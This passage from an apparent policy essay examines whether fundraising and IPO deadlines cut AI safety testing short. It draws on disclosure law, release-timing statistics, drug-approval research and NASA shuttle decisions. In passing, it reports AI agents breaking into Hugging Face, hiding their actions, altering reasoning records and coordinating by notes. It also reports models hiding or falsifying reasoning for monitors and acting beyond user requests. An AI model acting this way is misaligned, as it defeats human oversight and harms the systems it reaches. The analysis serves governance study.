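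Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might cost Anthropic money. Anthropic is not really at fault for this, because a prospectus is meant to inform people buying shares. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document about risks to the public, which would cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

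### Why liability makes disclosure fuller and more guarded

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares without mentioning that its model broke into a hospital's network. If the share price later falls 20% because of the news, investors could claim up to $2 billion. A company is therefore much safer disclosing such an incident in its prospectus, even if it might leave it out of a blog post.

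Courts have also let investors sue companies for describing a past event as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeal court allowed such a suit against Alphabet, whose filings warned of security problems in general terms after Google had already found a flaw exposing users' data. This legal risk probably explains some of Anthropic's clumsier phrasing, such as its statement that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

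The same liability discourages precision. A company gets much of the legal protection it wants by naming a risk. Estimating how likely the risk is adds little protection, and a published estimate can turn out to be wrong. A sentence like "our tests show a failure rate below 0.1%" helps a reader far more than "our safeguards may fail", but is much easier to sue over. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

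In another passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". Anthropic has an obvious interest in making that complaint. But if it is right, publishing a bad result has a drawback that the simple version of the theory leaves out, and more companies will prefer not to publish.

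### State laws and the federal inquiry

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some disclosures about testing mandatory. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

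If this law had applied in 2025, a company could not have started selling a model above the computing threshold 42 days before publishing its risk summary. The company also could not have avoided the duty by deciding for itself that the model was not a "frontier" one. Google might have argued that an experimental release didn't count, since the law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a model sold to subscribers. One weakness of the threshold is that a developer can fall below it by getting the same abilities from less computing power.

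California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a ten-thousandth of what a company raises by selling $10 billion of shares, so the fines will probably matter less than the embarrassment of being fined. Illinois has gone further and will require audits.

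The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its older power over unfair or deceptive business practices to investigate AI companies. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation begun that summer. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. The FTC has not established that either company broke the law. It can compel companies to hand over unpublished records, but a deception case usually starts from something a company told its customers, so the FTC has less basis for a case against a company that promises nothing about safety.

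| Who is told | What they learn about tests | When | Main legal risk if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in a private funding round | Whatever they negotiate, usually in confidence | Before they pay | Fraud claims, which generally require proof of knowledge or recklessness |
| Investors in an IPO | Risks and incidents that could hurt the company | At least 15 days before the road show | Section 11 claims, without proof of intent |
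| Customers and the public | The system card and, for large developers in California, a risk summary | Usually at launch | FTC action or state fines |
| California officials | Critical incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use | Within 15 days for incidents; about every three months for summaries | State fines |

Private investors may get the most detailed information, but they have to know what to ask. Figure AI, for example, allegedly showed two investors a safety plan.

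### Models in use before launch

In the table, disclosure to the public starts at launch, but developers now use their models heavily before then. Under SB 53, the duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state of California, which keeps them confidential.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies often haven't gone through much safety testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that published tests may not have been "representative" of where the models were in use. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring it applies to public versions when they hacked the three companies, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging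 Face attack. Testers sometimes need the safeguards off, but someone then has to make sure the model can't reach the internet.

Even now, it isn't clear that a company has to report such an attack. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. That might meet the description, though a company's lawyers could argue that it doesn't.

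The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before rolling it out across the company. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had been passing notes to one another for months, and the public first heard of the attack from the company the agents had broken into.

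## Whether financial deadlines cause the rush

Proving that a financial deadline cut a test short requires showing that the company would have tested for longer if the deadline had been later. Published test results don't establish this, because a company can publish every test it ran without explaining why it launched when it did. The public evidence about leading AI companies is less direct, consisting of dates, contract terms and insiders' accounts. There are some better measurements from other industries.

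### Releases close to financings

The table lists some of the largest funding rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each with a major model release close to it in time. It leaves out IPOs, employee share sales and separate investments by business partners.

| Company | Funding round | Announced | Release near it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.6 billion | 2 October 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 20 days before |
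| OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | 31 March 2025 | GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 14 days after |
| OpenAI | $122 billion | 31 March 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Under 30 days before |
| Anthropic | $3.5 billion | 3 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 7 days before |
| Anthropic | $13 billion | 2 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | 27 days after |
| Anthropic | $30 billion | 12 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 7 days before |
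| Anthropic | $65 billion | 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | Same day |
| xAI | $6 billion | 26 May 2024 | Grok-1.5, 28 March 2024 | 59 days before |
| xAI | $6 billion | 23 December 2024 | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 56 days after |
| xAI | $10 billion, half of it debt | About 1 July 2025 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | About a week after |
| xAI | $20 billion | 6 January 2026 | Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | 50 days before |

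Eight of the 11 rounds had a major release within 30 days, but companies that frequently release models would get a similar result by chance.

Suppose a company releases models at random, once every 42 days on average. The chance that it releases nothing in the 60 days surrounding a financing (30 on either side) is e^(−60/42), or 24%, so the chance of at least one release is 76%. Out of 11 financings, about eight would have a release nearby even if nobody had coordinated the timing. If the company released a model exactly every 42 days, every financing would have one.

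| Average time between releases | Chance of a release within 30 days of a financing | Chance of a release within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 94% | 49% |
| 42 days | 76% | 28% |
| 90 days | 49% | 14% |
| 150 days | 33% | 9% |

The three companies released models at different rates. The xAI models in the table, together with Grok-2, came out about 150 days apart on average. At that rate, one or two of xAI's four funding rounds would have a release nearby by chance, and one did. OpenAI and Anthropic had seven rounds between them, all with a release nearby. At one release every 42 days, that would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

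Anthropic's funding rounds fell closer to its releases than those of the other two companies did. Three of its four rounds came within a week of a release, which at the 42-day pace would happen by chance about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of coordination, and weaker still because the one-week window was chosen after seeing the dates. Even if Anthropic did coordinate, it may have held back the financing news until a model was ready, which need not shorten testing.

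The result also depends on what counts as a major release. OpenAI added a widely noticed image generator to ChatGPT six days before it announced its March 2025 funding round, and xAI updated Grok-2 in the same month as its December 2024 round. Including updates like these would produce more matches but also shorten the average time between releases, so more matches would occur by chance.

Adding more dates would help only slowly. If financial pressure raised the share of financings with a release nearby from 76% to 90%, a researcher would need about 45 financings to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The number of days each model spent in testing would be more useful. If models launched near a financing regularly got fewer days than the same company's other models, that would be hard to attribute to chance. Companies publish too few of those figures to make the comparison.

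### Good models attract money

Financing and releases could also be linked because a strong model makes it easier to raise money. A company that raises $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $700 billion gives the new investors 4.1% of its shares. If a successful launch first lifts the valuation to $900 billion, the company gives them only 3.2%. A company that expects a good model next month therefore has reason to wait before agreeing a price with investors. The financing would then follow the launch even if the company had not shortened its tests.

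Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 fits this explanation quite well. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) says the company had "vaulted ahead" of OpenAI in recent months, before it raised $65 billion. Investors were paying for success it had already had with customers.

A launch shortly before a funding deal doesn't prove that the company rushed to meet a financial deadline. A company that hurries a model out to impress investors will launch shortly before the deal, but so will one that waits for a good model before approaching them. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know which date the company set first, and whether it moved the launch or the deal when training overran.

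### Rivals and governments

Competitors' launches are the main alternative explanation for the rush. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and on 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. But rivals' launches can also coincide by chance. If a company has three rivals that each launch something every 42 days on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will launch within a week of any given date. A company with two such rivals would share a launch day with one of them by chance about once every two and a half years.

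The case for rivalry rests more on what people in the industry have said. The people who complained to the Financial Times about the testing of o3 blamed competition. In July 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said in a signed statement that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had acted on similar reasoning in February, when it dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, this "could result in a world that is less safe", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

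People in AI companies have a reason to prefer competition as the explanation for the rush, since being pressed by rivals looks better than wanting a higher share price. Still, competition accounts for cases that fundraising cannot. Google hurried out the Bard advert and the Gemini video when its parent company had plenty of money. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026 executives were asking governments and rivals to impose limits on everyone. Those requests make more sense if each company is afraid of falling behind than if its main problem is its own financial deal, although a limit on everyone would also protect a company's valuation while it slowed down.

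If financial deadlines cause the rush, a company will hurry before a deal and relax afterwards, whereas a company that fears its rivals will hurry all year.

A constant need for money would also make a company hurry all year. Anthropic, for example, had leases and other contracts that committed it to $900 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of that due within a year, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in its IPO at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees, which would cover those commitments for less than 14 months. A company in this position needs new revenue, and therefore new models, whether or not it has a deal to close.

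Governments also affect launch dates, usually by delaying them. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors may value AI laboratories less if the government can delay their best products. If so, investors care about release dates, and a company that announces a delay while selling shares risks a lower valuation.

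### Payments that depend on a milestone

Contracts could provide more direct evidence. Several of OpenAI's financings depended on the company reaching a goal, but most of the published conditions concern its legal structure, data centres or stock-market listing.

The Japanese investor SoftBank set the condition with the firmest date. When it agreed in March 2025 to lead the $40 billion round, it said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised itself as a more conventional profit-making company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October, two months early. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round had reportedly negotiated a similar condition that would let them ask for their money back. These terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish the reorganisation on time, but they didn't require it to release a model.

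In September 2025 the chip maker Nvidia announced a plan that tied money to construction instead. It would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of computing equipment. That could rush construction, but it sets no deadline for testing a model.

One of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft did depend on what OpenAI's models could do. Under terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that it had reached artificial general intelligence. So OpenAI had a financial reason to want a favourable test result, though the panel made it harder for the company to declare one by itself. But the agreement did not reward OpenAI for launching quickly.

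The effect of Amazon's $35 billion payment to OpenAI, which depended on either an undisclosed milestone or a US listing, is harder to judge. The condition need not have caused much of a rush, because Amazon's commitment ran until the end of 2028. If OpenAI could have used the money to avoid borrowing at 10% a year, each month's delay would have cost it about $290 million. Losing the payment would have cost 120 times as much, but a few more weeks of testing in 2026 would not have come close to causing that.

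Amazon had paid in full by the end of July 2026, so OpenAI no longer needed to list its shares to be sure of the $35 billion. That removed one reason to hurry its IPO, and six weeks later OpenAI announced a delay.

### The summer of the IPO filings

The dates that best fit a rush to raise money fall in late May and June 2026. Anthropic announced its $65 billion round and Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and filed its draft IPO papers on 1 June. On 11 June, Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks both companies had filed draft IPO papers, released their most powerful models and published warnings that AI was advancing too fast. They had also offered free developer tools to attract users. Anthropic's launches included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government ordered it to suspend three days later.

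Anthropic did not need to have a model on sale by the day it filed, though. It said the filing gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", and its shares started trading on 19 November, 171 days after the filing. In June, it could have tested a model for another month and still launched it well before the IPO. Launching early had some advantage, because a model released in June could bring in several months of sales before investors had to decide. But that advantage shrinks a little with each week of delay, so it gives less reason to skip a test than a closing date would.

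The two companies also didn't have much reason to race each other to the stock market. Axios advised readers not to focus too much on which went public first, since Wall Street already knew both well and would probably be able to compare their prospectuses. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June version of Mythos. The government's order suggests that officials did not think Anthropic was conservative enough, but it doesn't show that the IPO was the reason.

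### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down while it too was preparing an IPO. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

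On 18 August, OpenAI gave details of a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays" and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing work being monitored. A company that put impressing investors above everything else would not have chosen to do this.

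But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and another incident could have ruined an IPO. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Financial self-interest can therefore favour a delay when the danger is already public. The pause was also short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing the concern, going by the release date in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). It initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

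Anthropic took the opposite position in a report published on 14 August, saying that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies expected to go public, so an approaching IPO can't by itself explain why only OpenAI paused. Anthropic was closer to its IPO and had more to lose from a delay, which fits the idea of financial pressure. But the companies' accidents also differed, as Anthropic's models had gained access to outside systems after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet, while OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test environment.

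Anthropic had a stronger model, Model 2, that it was not planning to release. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so holding Model 2 back may not be a sign of restraint. Staff were already using the model heavily inside the company.

Early in September, Anthropic released versions of Fable and Mythos with looser safeguards, shortly before it was expected to publish its IPO prospectus. Axios reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity questions. The IPO may have influenced the timing, but customers had been complaining that the models refused legitimate requests, and a company with no plans to go public would also want to fix that.

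### OpenAI delays its IPO

On 11 September, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He wanted time to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate, and said, "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

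His explanation partly supports the critics. He has raised more private money than almost anyone, and he told Fortune that OpenAI must be free to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If going public would make such decisions harder, then his view implies that selling shares does put pressure on safety.

Safety may not have been the main reason for the delay. The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting until 2027. One of its main considerations was SpaceX's IPO, after which the shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September because of the war with Iran. If OpenAI wanted to wait for a better price, safety would have been a more attractive public explanation, though it could have had both reasons.

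On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a more expensive decision, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

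OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when it cancelled the launch. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading company putting a test result ahead of a launch while raising money. Four weeks later the target valuation was $150 billion lower, but it is unknown whether the cancellation contributed to the drop. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, who supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

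### Anthropic's IPO and the models it kept back

Anthropic went ahead in November, charging $83 a share after telling investors to expect $70 to $78. Each extra dollar brought in about $956 million, so the $5 above that range was worth nearly $4.8 billion. News in the final week that lowered the price by 1% would have cost the company about $790 million. Anthropic therefore had a strong financial reason to avoid bad news that week, but there is no public evidence that it shortened or hid a test because of it.

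Five days after the shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

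That fear is about a future decision. The companies had not yet released the models, so they were holding back products they could have sold. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The employees' opinions still matter because employees know the executives and the models better than outsiders do. They also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, a complaint that would apply even in a company with no investors.

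### Drug reviews before a deadline

Researchers have measured the effects of deadlines more carefully in medicine, where regulators record when they approved each drug and what went wrong afterwards. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to act on most applications within a fixed number of months. The FDA can meet the target by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence, so the deadline doesn't force it to approve anything.

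In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before these deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later getting the FDA's most serious kind of warning (1.2 to 20.5).

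Those intervals are very wide because regulators rarely withdraw a drug. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean a rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline. The ends of the interval would give rates of about 2.6% and 36%, so the effect could have been anywhere from small to very large.

Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA challenged the study in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published it, and the journal printed the researchers' corrections in the same issue that July. The original ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, but later research supports the general finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other co-authors again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They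 also found signs that the deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review, when a reviewer would raise any last doubts.

The drugs themselves might explain part of the pattern. Easy decisions take less time, so the drugs still under review near a deadline tend to be harder to judge, and they might have caused more problems anyway. But this can't easily explain why drugs approved just before a deadline would cause more problems than those approved after it, which should be at least as hard to judge.

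Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li largely avoided that problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) by studying dates unrelated to when a company applied. They found that regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and just before their own countries' major holidays. No quota or official deadline required this, and the researchers think reviewers were trying to finish pending work. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most.

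A difficult drug is no more likely to come up for a decision just before a holiday, unless companies time their applications with that in mind. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, since more widely used drugs generate more of them. But nobody stood to make money from a December approval in particular, so the study suggests that an ordinary calendar date can make a review less careful. A conference date or the Christmas holidays might affect AI testing in the same way that critics say fundraising does.

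### Injuries and earnings targets

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel studied an explicitly financial deadline. They combined US government records of injuries at individual workplaces with stock-market analysts' profit forecasts for the companies that owned them. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or barely beat a forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably.

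Companies that only just reach a target are more likely to have made a special effort to do so. Caskey and Ozel found that such companies gave employees more work and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance. The link to injuries was stronger where unions were weaker and where injuries did less to raise a company's insurance premiums, which suggests that managers cut safety more when injuries would cost the company less.

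The study was not an experiment, so a busy year could have raised both profits and injuries. But if demand were the whole explanation, companies that beat their forecasts by a wide margin should also have had high injury rates, and they didn't. The effect is also much smaller than the original drug study's odds ratios suggest. A workplace that normally has 40 injuries a year would have two to six more.

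### Small companies with one drug

In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein compared small biotechnology companies that had never successfully developed a drug with large, established ones. They followed 235 potential cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that it works. Their drugs then had much less promising results in the second phase and were less likely to reach the third phase or win approval.

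The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which could most easily have waited. This is evidence against the explanation that small companies were desperate to show investors some progress. Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers did not want to abandon their only promising drug, partly because their own jobs depended on it. Large companies had other drugs to work on, and plentiful cash let the small ones continue with a bad drug for longer.

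If that is right, lacking another product can matter more than lacking money. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A start-up with a single robot or app has nothing else to sell, and a large funding round might make it less willing to admit that the product does not work.

### How far the results apply to AI

The drug studies suggest that people check less carefully as a deadline approaches, even when they have no shares to sell and can refuse to approve a product. AI testers are similarly short of time and reluctant to object late. AI companies also have a more direct financial interest in the test results than the FDA does.

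But an AI company sets most of its own dates. It can move a launch or, as OpenAI showed, put off an IPO, whereas an FDA reviewer can't change the target date. A developer can also repair a model after release more easily than a drug company can change a pill, so a hurried approval may do less lasting harm if the fault is reversible. The effect sizes in these studies therefore can't be applied to AI, and an odds ratio for drug withdrawals can't be used to estimate how often a hurried model will help someone attack a hospital.

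Researchers would struggle to measure an equivalent effect in AI. Suppose 5% of models launched without a deadline have a serious failure, and 15% of those launched just before one do. A study would need about 140 launches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Three companies that each release a model every 42 days would take almost 11 years to reach that number, even if half of all launches came just before a deadline, and the models and tests would change completely in that time.

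The injury study may soon be the closest match for Anthropic, which has gone from one movable deadline, its IPO, to four fixed ones a year. A company listed in the US has to report its results every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts for it to beat. A researcher could later check whether Anthropic launches more models, or tests them for fewer days, towards the end of quarters in which it barely meets those forecasts.

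## Giving someone inside the company the power to delay a launch

A company can guard against a rushed launch by giving someone the power to stop it and making sure that person loses little by using that power. It can do this without knowing whether investors, rivals or its own schedule caused the rush. Robert Gruendel says he had no such power at Figure, and the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update apparently had none either.

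### The parts of a sign-off

A safety sign-off can look strict on paper and still give way the first time it is inconvenient. How well it holds up depends mostly on:

- who decides, and whether they are also responsible for meeting the launch date
- who appoints and pays them, and who can dismiss them
- what evidence they must see before they decide
- whether the launch stops or goes ahead if they have not decided in time
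- who can overrule them
- whether anyone records an override and reports it outside the launch team

Reviewers' power to delay a launch depends partly on what happens if they haven't decided by the launch date. Suppose they get the last test results on Monday evening and the launch is on Tuesday. If the company needs their signature, it has to wait or find someone willing to overrule them. If they can only object, the company can launch while they are still reading, so managers who want to avoid an objection benefit from late testing.

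### NASA before Challenger and after Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints stiffened in the cold. On the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at 53°F, hot gas had leaked past some of them.

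NASA's managers challenged the advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend a launch, without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

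The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised NASA's plan to increase shuttle missions from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990.

The engineers' evidence was mixed, because seals had also leaked on a warm day. But in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from pre-launch data that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of that risk.

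Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. They could not, so the launch went ahead. The NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection. Mulloy had also placed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 because of the seals, then waived it for each flight through Challenger's. He was responsible for supplying boosters on schedule and could also waive a safety restriction that threatened the schedule.

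In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers cancelled the request. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. NASA had been working towards launching a section of the International Space Station on a fixed date, 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had once again been expected to prove there was a danger.

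The board proposed an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

NASA first gave this authority to selected engineers who reported to its chief engineer instead of to the shuttle programme. By 2006 it had replaced that system with one that ran through its regional centres. This kept the authority close to people who knew the hardware, but the centre directors in the chain of command also had to support the programmes based at their centres. NASA still has technical authorities, and their disagreements with programme managers can go up to its administrator.

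In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency had fixed another source of loose foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. Discovery flew safely that July, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. The public knew before the launch who had objected and who had overruled them, whereas the officials who approved the Challenger launch in 1986 had not known this about their own decision.

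### OpenAI's two safety bodies

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reads one report on the model's dangerous abilities and another on its safeguards. It can ask for more tests, but it only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so a launch can go ahead before the group has finished its review.

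OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It does not promise to tell the public when leadership rejects the group's advice. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with newer laws in California and the European Union, but the framework refers readers to the 2025 rules for decisions about releases.

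The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, has more power. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, under conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On these matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission (making sure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity), not shareholders' financial interests.

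The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. A second director must do the same within a year of the reorganisation. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also includes this condition. OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the state's written consent, and it must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. In these respects, the committee is closer to what the Columbia investigators wanted than the advisory group is.

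The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, quotes this testimony in a review of how well OpenAI has kept to the conditions. The models and the lengths of the delays are not public. Because Kolter was under oath, his testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a launch, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the company badly wanted to go ahead.

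The committee may not have made the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Beaumont (2026) attributes the security concerns to OpenAI's researchers in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

The committee also has weaknesses. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added two directors to both boards, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. By September it had not named the second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, who was due in late October. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security" or whether the right would survive an IPO.

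A launch veto also does nothing about danger before launch. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an ongoing test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed such tests three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

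OpenAI has since introduced what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" for Astra and similar models. By that description, staff cannot use a new model internally until it has been through the evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) doesn't explain who can lift the block.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

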